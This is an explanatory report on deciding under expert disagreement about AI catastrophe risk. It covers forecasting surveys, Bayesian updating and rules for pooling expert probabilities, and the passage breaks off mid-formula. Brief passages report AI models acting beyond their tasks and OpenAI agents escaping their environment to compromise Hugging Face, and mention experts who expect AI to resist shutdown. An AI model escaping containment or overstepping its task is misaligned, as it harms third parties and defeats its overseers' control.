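# How organizations should act when AI experts are deeply and persistently split

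## What the experts disagree about, and why more data may not settle it

Computer scientists, forecasters, economists and policy specialists disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and about what anyone should do about it. The gravest outcome in dispute is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the 0.12% given by another group. The concerned side of the dispute gives AI catastrophe this century a substantial probability, and the sceptical side gives it a very small one.

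Organizations have to act while the experts still disagree. A laboratory must decide whether to train its next model, a funder where to send its grants, a regulator whether to hold back a release, and a legislature whether to impose rules on the whole industry. Each could average the experts' views, back the experts with the best record, have them debate, or look for a policy that works tolerably well whoever is right. Which approach makes sense depends largely on why the experts disagree. If they only lack facts, research should bring them together in time, and the organization needs a way to manage until then. If they disagree about what the facts would show, waiting may achieve very little.

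### The split in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists for forecasts. It also asks members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question on catastrophe concerned an event much smaller than extinction, in which AI directly causes the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

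The panellists gave estimates for two scenarios. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

A median doesn't show how much the panellists disagree, and on LEAP's questions they often disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the total variation in 339 experts' forecasts into each expert's uncertainty about their own answer and the disagreement between experts. Disagreement made up 51% of the variation across the questions that allowed this split. When forecasting the share of new drug revenue that AI-discovered drugs will earn in 2040, the top quarter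 of experts expected more than half and the bottom quarter less than a tenth. The 2% and the 10% are therefore best read as the middle of a wide range of forecasts rather than as a consensus.

Surveys of AI researchers can leave opposite impressions, partly because their questions differ. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used more than 4,000 researchers' answers to an open question about what worried them most, and concluded that it was not the existential threat. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable models). The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 5% chance, worry more from day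 to day about misinformation, and want a slowdown because of both risks or for other reasons.

Experts can also split into two camps with few people in between. This unusual pattern appeared in a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from foreign policy specialists in North America. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether they expected two or three actors, or dozens, to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Some 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. The average answer would be close to the middle of the scale, where few respondents placed themselves.

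When asked how coherent the world's rules for AI would be, the same respondents clustered at the low end, with a median of 29, so a general habit of choosing extreme answers probably doesn't explain their split on the capability question. In a companion piece, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest two incompatible pictures of how AI develops. In one, performance keeps improving with model size, data and computing power, so frontier models stay expensive and few can afford them. In the other, new algorithms and chips make frontier models small and cheap. Their fuller report also allows that respondents may have understood "diffusion" in different ways. Only 39% of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with the technical side of AI, so the survey is better evidence about the people who advise governments than about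 the people who build the systems.

### Pace or consequences?

Much of the public argument is about how fast AI will improve. If that were also the main source of the experts' disagreement, each new generation of models would help resolve it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is for economic forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

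The method works as follows. Each economist gave a probability that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid. Each also gave a low, a middle and a high forecast of American GDP growth, once for the world they actually expected and once for the rapid one. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of forecasts and worked out what the economist must believe about growth if progress were not rapid. They then pooled all the distributions and applied the law of total variance:

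total variance = average variance inside the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Each term on the right divides once more, into the uncertainty inside individual forecasters' heads and the disagreement between forecasters. For growth to 2030 the four shares are these:

| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
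| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

In the right-hand column, disagreement about how a given level of AI progress would affect growth accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about which level AI will reach accounts for 0.3%. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

Rough arithmetic shows why. An economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress a 6.7% probability, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20%. But the typical economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point higher if progress is rapid, so this disagreement about pace changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Economists' forecasts of growth if progress is rapid vary much more, from 2.9% at the lower quartile to 4.5% at the upper.

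The result depends on who was sampled. If the sample had included many people who expect rapid AI to bring growth of 20% a year, differences over pace would have counted for much more, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the most extreme views in the industry. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that the disagreement is about the AI and hardly about the economics. The scenarios are also imprecise. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture different AI systems, and the decomposition would count that as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations mostly described similar systems. They also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent.

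That decomposition covers GDP, and nobody has published the same analysis for the risk of catastrophe, which is what divides the concerned and sceptical sides. In the LEAP medians, experts put the risk five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, while the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of about 170. The definitions of catastrophe differ, so the comparison is loose, but agreement about pace alone seems unlikely to close a gap that large.

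### Facts, evidence and values

Experts may disagree, first, because they are missing a fact. In LEAP's early waves, a quarter of the experts gave AI less than a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance above 81%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. A proof found with AI's help would settle a question like this for both groups, because they agree on what counts as an answer.

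Often, though, the experts have the same facts and weigh them differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in LEAP's fourth wave, some forecasters attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise their revenues dramatically without hiring. In the ninth wave, when Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model, some panellists took this as a sign that government restrictions were near, and others argued that voluntary restraint would take their place. Such differences often reflect a preference for one kind of evidence. The economists in the NBER study relied on historical base rates and on the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. Someone who thinks that machines able to replace human researchers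 have no real precedent will give those base rates much less weight.

People can also disagree because their values differ, even when their forecasts are nearly the same. In the NBER study, the public's central forecasts for growth and labour force participation differed only modestly from the economists'. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists, even though the economists expected it to raise participation more than any of the other five policies. Some of that gap in support may come from beliefs about costs that the survey did not measure, but better growth forecasts would probably not remove it.

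The philosopher Robert Fogelin described an extreme form of the problem in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He argued that ordinary argument works because the parties share many beliefs and ways of settling doubts. A disagreement is deep when the parties' underlying principles clash, so that what one side offers as a reason does not count as one for the other. People can be angry or stubborn without disagreeing deeply. Fogelin used abortion and affirmative action as examples, and concluded that argument cannot resolve such cases because the conditions it depends on are absent.

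The dispute over AI risk only partly fits this description, because both sides reason with probabilities, accept most of the same reports about what AI systems have done, and can name events that would shift their views. A weaker notion fits better. In what this report calls a worldview disagreement, the parties differ over what counts as evidence and how strongly it counts, so the same data need not bring them together. Probability theory makes it possible to identify which details determine whether it does.

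### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the danger is real. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's view.

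Suppose a concerned forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the danger is real (odds of 1 to 4), and a sceptical forecaster starts with 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999). Findings then arrive one at a time, each independent of the others given whether the danger is real. In the first pair of columns below, both forecasters consider every finding ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. In the second pair, the concerned forecaster considers each finding three times as likely if the danger is real, while the sceptical forecaster considers it equally likely either way.

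| Findings | Concerned, ratio 10 | Sceptical, ratio 10 | Concerned, ratio 3 | Sceptical, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 42.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 69.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 87.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 95.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.996% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 0.1% |

When the forecasters interpret the findings the same way, even a huge difference in their starting points mostly disappears, though later than one might expect. After two findings they are 87 percentage points apart, much further than at the start, and someone who checked then could easily conclude that the evidence was driving them apart. Two or three findings later they nearly agree. When they interpret the findings differently, more findings widen the gap. The concerned forecaster approaches certainty and the sceptical forecaster keeps the same estimate,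 although both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

The sceptical forecaster may have good reason for a ratio of 1. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said some of their models had acted beyond the tasks they had been given. To turn these disclosures into a likelihood ratio, a forecaster needs to know how often such incidents would happen in a world where AI poses no great danger. A sceptic could say they would happen all the time, because new software goes wrong and companies fix it, while a concerned forecaster could say they would be rare. We can observe only one world, so neither can check their answer against a sample of safe ones. Arguing about the ratio may bring them closer, but they will need further evidence, which each will again weigh in their own way. The only observation they would both interpret the same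 way is the catastrophe itself, which would come too late to be useful.

### A safeguard that one side would buy

To see how this affects a decision, suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a safeguard costs 1 unit and halves the risk. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard, the expected cost is 100*p* without it and 1 + 50*p* with it. The safeguard is therefore worth buying when 50*p* is greater than 1, that is, when the risk exceeds 2%.

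The concerned side's estimate of 20% gives an average loss of 20 units without the safeguard and 11 with it, so that side adopts it. The sceptical side's estimate of 0.12% gives an average loss of 0.12 units without the safeguard and 1.06 with it, so that side refuses it. Both calculations are correct. If the LEAP medians for 2100 can be used for *p*, the median expert would be exactly indifferent in the slow world and would adopt the safeguard in the rapid one.

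People can disagree about the size of the loss and the price of the safeguard as well as the probability. A sceptic who valued the lives of future generations highly enough to put the loss from a catastrophe at 2,000 units would buy the safeguard even at a probability of 0.12%, because the threshold would fall to 0.1%. If the safeguard cost 5 units, the threshold would rise to 10%. With the original loss and price, the two forecasters who read the evidence alike would both buy after only two findings, when their probabilities were 96.2% and 9.1%, long before they agreed about the danger.

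OpenAI and the Trump administration faced choices of this kind in autumn 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also reported that the administration refused to consider a pause because China would not pause either. That position amounts to saying that the safeguard costs far more than 1.

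Decision-makers also differ in what they can do. A laboratory can pause a training run and restart it a few weeks later. A funder can split its budget between the two sides' recommendations. A regulator has to work within its statute and give reasons that opponents can challenge. A legislature decides for concerned and sceptical citizens together, and it has to vote yes or no on a bill that would make the safeguard compulsory, even with expert estimates as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

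## Combining all the experts' estimates into one

A legislature voting on the safeguard cannot act on both 20% and 0.12%. The most direct solution is pooling, which combines the experts' probabilities into one by a fixed rule. The legislature can then compare the result with the 2% threshold.

Pooling uses every expert's estimate, whereas picking one expert discards what the others know. Anyone who has the estimates and the rule for combining them can check the arithmetic. If the organization fixes the rule before it sees the estimates, nobody can tilt the result afterwards by choosing whom to believe. Experts can still exaggerate, but each one moves an average only in proportion to their weight.

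A pool also does better than the typical expert in it. For a simple average this follows from algebra. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which for a single question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). For any set of estimates:

error of the average = average of the errors − variance of the estimates

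If the catastrophe happens, the squared errors of the 20% and 0.12% estimates are 0.640 and 0.998, which average 0.819, and the squared error of their average estimate is 0.809. If it does not happen, the two sides' errors average 0.020 and the average estimate's error is 0.010. In both cases the difference is 0.010, which is the variance between the two estimates. The average estimate therefore has a smaller error than the expected error from choosing a side at random, although its error is always larger than that of the side that proves right.

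The best pool depends on how forecasts are scored. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden about proper scores, which reward forecasters for reporting what they really think. Every proper score has a matching pool that guarantees the largest possible gain over trusting a random expert. The linear pool matches squared error, and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. An organization that chooses between these pools is therefore also deciding how heavily to penalize confident mistakes.

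### Should the experts average with each other?

Some philosophers think rationality requires something like averaging. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended the equal-weight view of disagreement between epistemic peers. Someone is your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you expect that the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. On the equal-weight view, you should still think you are equally likely to be right after a peer disagrees with you.

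Elga's argument uses a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch the finish. You are confident that Horse A won, and your friend is confident that Horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were right. After many such disagreements, you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever having seen an official result. Elga considers this absurd, because you would only have compared your friend's opinions with your own.

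Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar view from everyday cases. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one calculates $43 each while the other calculates $45. Each should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right. In a case closer to the AI dispute, two doctors study the same patient and the same literature. One is 65% confident in the simpler diagnosis, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data slightly better. Christensen argues that a doctor who accepts that the colleague's weighting is just as reasonable cannot comfortably order an excruciating treatment based on their own. The doctor should either move towards the colleague's estimate or conclude that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly.

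Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view lets opinions swamp the evidence. Suppose two people study the same material, one arrives at 80% and the other at 20%, and the material supports 20%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one of them had read the evidence correctly. The view also implies that if the evidence supports 30% and two people misread it as 70% and 90%, they would both be reasonable in settling on 80%. Kelly does accept averaging in one situation, when a third party cannot see the evidence and knows only that two equally well-informed people gave 20% and 80%. That third party can do no better than 50%.

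Many legislators are close to being that third party, but a frontier laboratory is not, because it employs people who can examine the evidence themselves. On Kelly's view, those people should do so before anyone averages opinions.

Elga also limits the equal-weight view in a way that matters for AI. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from terminally ill infants, and how central rights are to ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong, because she thinks Beth is wrong about so many of the related questions. Ann therefore does not count Beth as a peer, so under the equal-weight view she does not have to split the difference.

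Experts on the two sides of the AI dispute are often in the same position. They disagree about catastrophe, and also about whether future systems will have goals of their own and whether people will be able to switch them off, so the equal-weight view gives them little reason to converge. The view is more demanding for an outside organization, which should weight each side by how likely it would have thought that side to be right before considering the disputed arguments. An organization with no opinion on catastrophe or the connected questions would start near equal weights.

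### Four rules applied to the safeguard

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities, where the weights add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average of their odds, written *o* here:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

Dividing the pooled odds by 1 plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. If a question has more than two possible answers, the rule takes the geometric average of the experts' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1.

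The median is the middle estimate when all of them are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. Extremizing moves a pooled estimate further from 50%, by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

*Aggregating forecasts* describes research that fitted *a* to forecasting data and put the best value between 1.161 and 3.921.

In this case, whether the organization adopts the safeguard depends on the pooling rule. With equal weights, the linear pool of 20% and 0.12% is 10.06%, well above the 2% threshold, so the organization adopts it. The logarithmic pool, also with equal weights, combines the odds, which are 0.25 and about 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.70%, so the organization rejects the safeguard.

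The next table also shows how many members of a 101-person panel would need to be concerned for the safeguard to pass, if every concerned member estimated 20%, every sceptical member estimated 0.12%, and all estimates had equal weight.

| Rule | Pooled risk, two sides weighted equally | Decision | Concerned members needed out of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.06% | Adopt | 10 |
| Median | 10.06% | Adopt | 51 |
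| Logarithmic pool | 1.70% | Refuse | 54 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with a = 1.161 | 0.89% | Refuse | 64 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with a = 3.921 | 0.00001% | Refuse | Even 101 is too few |

The concerned side needs 9.5% of the weight to determine the decision under the linear pool and about 53% under the logarithmic pool. The linear pool depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, which supplies 10 of the 10.06 percentage points. If the sceptical side cut its estimate tenfold, to 0.012%, the linear pool would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.70% to 0.54%. A single expert who answers exactly zero brings the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the others estimate.

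The better rule depends on how the organization interprets the two numbers. If it believes that one side has roughly the right picture of AI, and gives each side a 50% chance of being the one, the ordinary rules of probability lead to the linear pool. The decision also matches the average of the two sides' own calculations, since the concerned side expects the safeguard to save 9 units, the sceptical side expects it to lose 0.94, and the average is a saving of 4.03. If the organization instead sees both numbers as imperfect estimates based on the same evidence, and expects the right answer to be somewhere in between, the logarithmic pool makes more sense. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests this pool for experts who have reviewed the same articles and come to different conclusions.

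A worldview disagreement looks more like the former case. The two sides' estimates come from incompatible pictures of the technology, and there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. This gives the linear pool an advantage, but the combined estimate then depends mostly on the weights the organization chooses.

Extremizing is for experts who hold different pieces of evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine a panel of climate experts who all start from a low probability and each reach 90% after seeing their own private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in such cases, and extremizing is a rough substitute. The same reasoning can also lower the combined probability. In an example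 of Lohn's, two experts with independent evidence put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and the combined figure is 4.2%.

To multiply probabilities, though, the organization has to know what probability the experts started from. If both sides of the safeguard example started from 50%, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and the combined estimate is 0.03%. If both started from 1%, the concerned side's 20% reflects strong evidence of danger, and the combined estimate is 2.9%, enough to adopt the safeguard. The two sides probably had no common starting point, and they have read many of the same papers and incident reports, so the organization has little reason to extremize. The highest exponent in the table would turn even a unanimous estimate of 20% into 0.43%.

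### What each rule preserves

The choice of rule also affects whether the pooled estimate remains sensible when questions are divided up or new evidence arrives. Theorists usually compare rules by the properties they preserve, and three matter most here.

One property a pooling method can have is agreement with marginal probabilities. Suppose experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe through deliberate misuse and the chance of one through loss of control, defined so that they cannot both happen. An organization could pool the estimates for each kind and add the results, or add each expert's two estimates and pool the totals. The linear pool gives the same answer either way, but the logarithmic pool and the median may not. Dietrich and List explain that this property protects against agenda manipulation, because nobody can change the pooled probability of one event by adding other events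 to the list or removing them.

The protection has a drawback, which *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) illustrates with an example. Mr X asks two political science professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He also asks each of them for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes this possibility seriously, Mr X should ignore that professor's opinion about the residence as well. A rule that combines only the answers about the residence cannot use this information. Similarly, an AI expert's answers to other questions may show how far to trust their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

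Another desirable property is external Bayesianity, which means that if all the experts learn the same thing and interpret it the same way, the organization gets the same result whether it pools their estimates before or after they update. Suppose a reassuring finding arrives that both sides consider six times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. If the organization has already taken the linear pool, its estimate falls from 10.06% to 1.83%, so it refuses the safeguard. If each side updates first, their estimates fall to 4.0% and 0.02%, which average 2.01%, so it adopts the safeguard. Someone who chose when to publish the finding could therefore control the decision. The logarithmic pool gives 0.29% in either order.

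With a logarithmic pool, updating on shared evidence before or after combining the estimates gives the same result. The pool's weights add up to 1, so evidence that every expert has used counts exactly once. Extremizing multiplies the weights by a factor *a*, so the same evidence counts *a* times and the order matters.

This property is less valuable in a worldview disagreement because it assumes that everyone assigns the evidence the same likelihood ratio. The two forecasters who interpreted the same five findings differently ended up at 98.4% and 0.1%. The linear pool of their estimates is 49%, and further findings will never raise it above about 50%, the weight given to the concerned forecaster. By that stage, the organization is mostly acting on its own choice of weights. The logarithmic pool is only 20% after five findings, but it would keep rising towards 100% as more arrived, even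 though one forecaster saw no reason to change their estimate.

The remaining property is preservation of independence. Many arguments for AI catastrophe are chains of steps, and an organization might pool the experts' estimates for each step and multiply the results. This can give a different answer from pooling their estimates for the whole chain. Suppose two experts agree that a chain's two steps are independent, but one gives each step a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. Averaging step by step gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the chain. The experts' own probabilities for the whole chain are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41.

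The two results differ because the steps are no longer independent in the linear pool. If the first step happens, the pooled probability of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82. This makes sense if one expert is right and the organization does not know which, since the first step is then good evidence for the expert who predicted it. An organization that uses the linear pool should therefore ask each expert for the probability of the whole chain.

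The logarithmic pool does better on this point if the organization applies it to all four combinations of the two steps happening or not. Each combination then gets 0.25, and the steps stay independent. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) states the general theorem, which applies when every expert's full probability distribution splits into the same independent parts. Dietrich and List point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to every pair of events that the experts consider independent. If the organization asks only whether both steps will happen, the logarithmic pool of 0.81 and 0.01 is 0.17 instead of 0.25, so it fails to agree with marginal probabilities.

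| Rule | Agrees with marginal probabilities | Consistent under shared evidence | Preserves independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | No | No |
| Logarithmic pool | No | Yes | Only in the case just described |
| Median | No | Only for a single yes/no question and an odd number of experts | No |

No rule that gives weight to more than one expert can have all three properties. Dietrich and List trace this to a theorem that Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools both agree with marginal probabilities and keep any opinion that all the experts share. But a linear pool lacks the other two properties unless one expert has all the weight.

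Some statisticians are not worried by this. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley, and later Genest and Zidek, argued that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and so need not behave like one. That is a fair point, but an organization that acts on the pooled distribution still faces the reversals described above.

### Who is on the panel, and what the question was

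The most common objection to pooling is more practical: the choice of panel and the wording of the question may determine the result before any rule is applied. For example, if a panel of 101 uses the linear pool, the safeguard passes with ten concerned members but not with nine, so the choice of a single member could decide the outcome.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides good evidence on how a question's wording affects experts' estimates. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, so the results are now more useful as evidence about surveys than as a record of current opinion. All respondents were asked to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome. About 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human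 extinction as the example. Random groups of respondents also answered one of three direct questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the share giving at least 10% was 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the question.

The 51% came from a question that counted only disasters caused by a failure to control AI, while the 47% came from one that covered AI advances in general. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but coherent answers should have made the 51% figure the lower of the two.

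Whether these differences affect a decision depends on the threshold. The median was 5% or 10% for every wording, so the safeguard passes each time at its original price of 1 unit. If it cost 3 units, the threshold would be 6%, and the safeguard would pass only with the wordings that gave a median of 10%. Using the mean instead of the median could also change the result. On the question about five kinds of outcome, the same answers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes.

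Wording can have much larger effects on people who are less used to small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger, Rosenberg and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. They gave far lower answers when they had first seen the odds of some other rare events.

The choice of panel can change an organization's decision. In the same team's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among generalists in existential risk. An organization with a threshold of 2% would reject the safeguard if it used the superforecasters' median, be indifferent if it used the nuclear and biological experts' median, and support the safeguard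 if it used either of the other two.

Other researchers think that asking for probabilities is itself a mistake. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the full results of the University College London survey, which collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. They criticize the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and note that the organization behind that survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, 3.4% of answers to the open question about respondents' greatest worry named existential risk, and 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

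Their criticism of the framing is reasonable, but their alternative also frames the question, by asking for one greatest worry. This produces a ranking, which an organization cannot compare with a 2% threshold. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment account for another 4%, 2% and 1%. The four categories total about 10% at most, since some answers fell into more than one. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and in both surveys the people who replied may differ from those who did not.

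Another difficulty is that what experts know tends to correlate with what they conclude. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated, and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Experts in the other see AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Linked disagreements like these stopped Ann from counting Beth as a peer.

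Those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Only 21% of the sample knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

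Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence tended to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who consider the risk negligible have little reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants short passages to read and found no clear effect on their views, although reading one short passage doesn't make someone familiar with a field. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship programme.

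Even so, the pattern makes it hard to define "expert" neutrally. Requiring familiarity with the safety literature would probably raise the pooled estimate. Requiring engineering experience might lower it, because Field found that the more concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Both are sensible qualifications for judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but both are correlated with the answer people give.

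### Making the choices visible

Defenders of pooling can reply that organizations should address these problems by building better panels. An organization can divide its panel into groups, such as machine learning researchers, safety researchers, economists and forecasters, and fix each group's share of the weight in advance. The result then depends on those shares rather than on how many people in each group respond. If the four groups in the 2022 tournament have equal weight, the average of their medians is 2.5% and the safeguard passes. If superforecasters have half the weight and the other groups split the rest equally, the average is 1.8% and it fails. Someone has to choose the shares, perhaps based on past accuracy, but at least the choice is public and its effect is easy to calculate.

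Publishing each group's results separately also helps. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 (strong agreement) when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. The whole sample averaged 3.1, mostly because two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Results can also be published separately for each wording of a question. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of a question to random groups, so readers can see how much the wording mattered. They also paid respondents and revealed little about the topic in the invitations, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

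Finally, an organization can report the result under several rules and check whether the decision changes. With the two sides weighted equally, the linear and logarithmic pools both support the safeguard if it costs less than about 0.85 units, and both reject it if it costs more than about 5.03. Between those costs, the decision depends on which rule is used. The safeguard costs 1 unit, so a regulator who published only the linear pool's 10.06% or only the logarithmic pool's 1.70% would be hiding the fact that the choice of rule determined the decision.

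## Giving more weight to experts who have been right before

The linear pool puts the risk at 10.06% if the two sides are weighted equally. Equal weights are an assumption, which makes sense if the organization cannot tell who is better at judging uncertain questions, but often it could find out. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies in which specialists also answered test questions. Fewer than a third of the specialists gave uncertainty ranges statistically consistent with the true answers.

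Experts on the same panel can differ enormously in accuracy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in the same 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. An organization that gives such experts equal weight forgoes information about their accuracy that it could have gathered in a few hours of their time. Weights based on test scores are also easier to defend, because the organization can set them without looking at what anyone thinks about the disputed question.

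### How the classical model works

The best-developed method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and others at Delft University of Technology began to publish in the 1980s. Aspinall (2006) sets out the steps in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*.

The organization first writes seed questions about the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organization does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, with implied probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

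Suppose ten seed questions all ask for percentages, and the true answers are 12, 28, 40, 46, 49, 51, 54, 58, 66 and 81. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each of three experts gives the same three numbers for every question. Ana says 25, 50 and 75, Ben says 30, 50 and 70, and Carla says 45, 50 and 55.

The calibration score measures how well the bands match the truth. If *p* stands for the four stated probabilities, *s* for the shares of true answers that landed in each band, and *N* for the number of questions, the mismatch is

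D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

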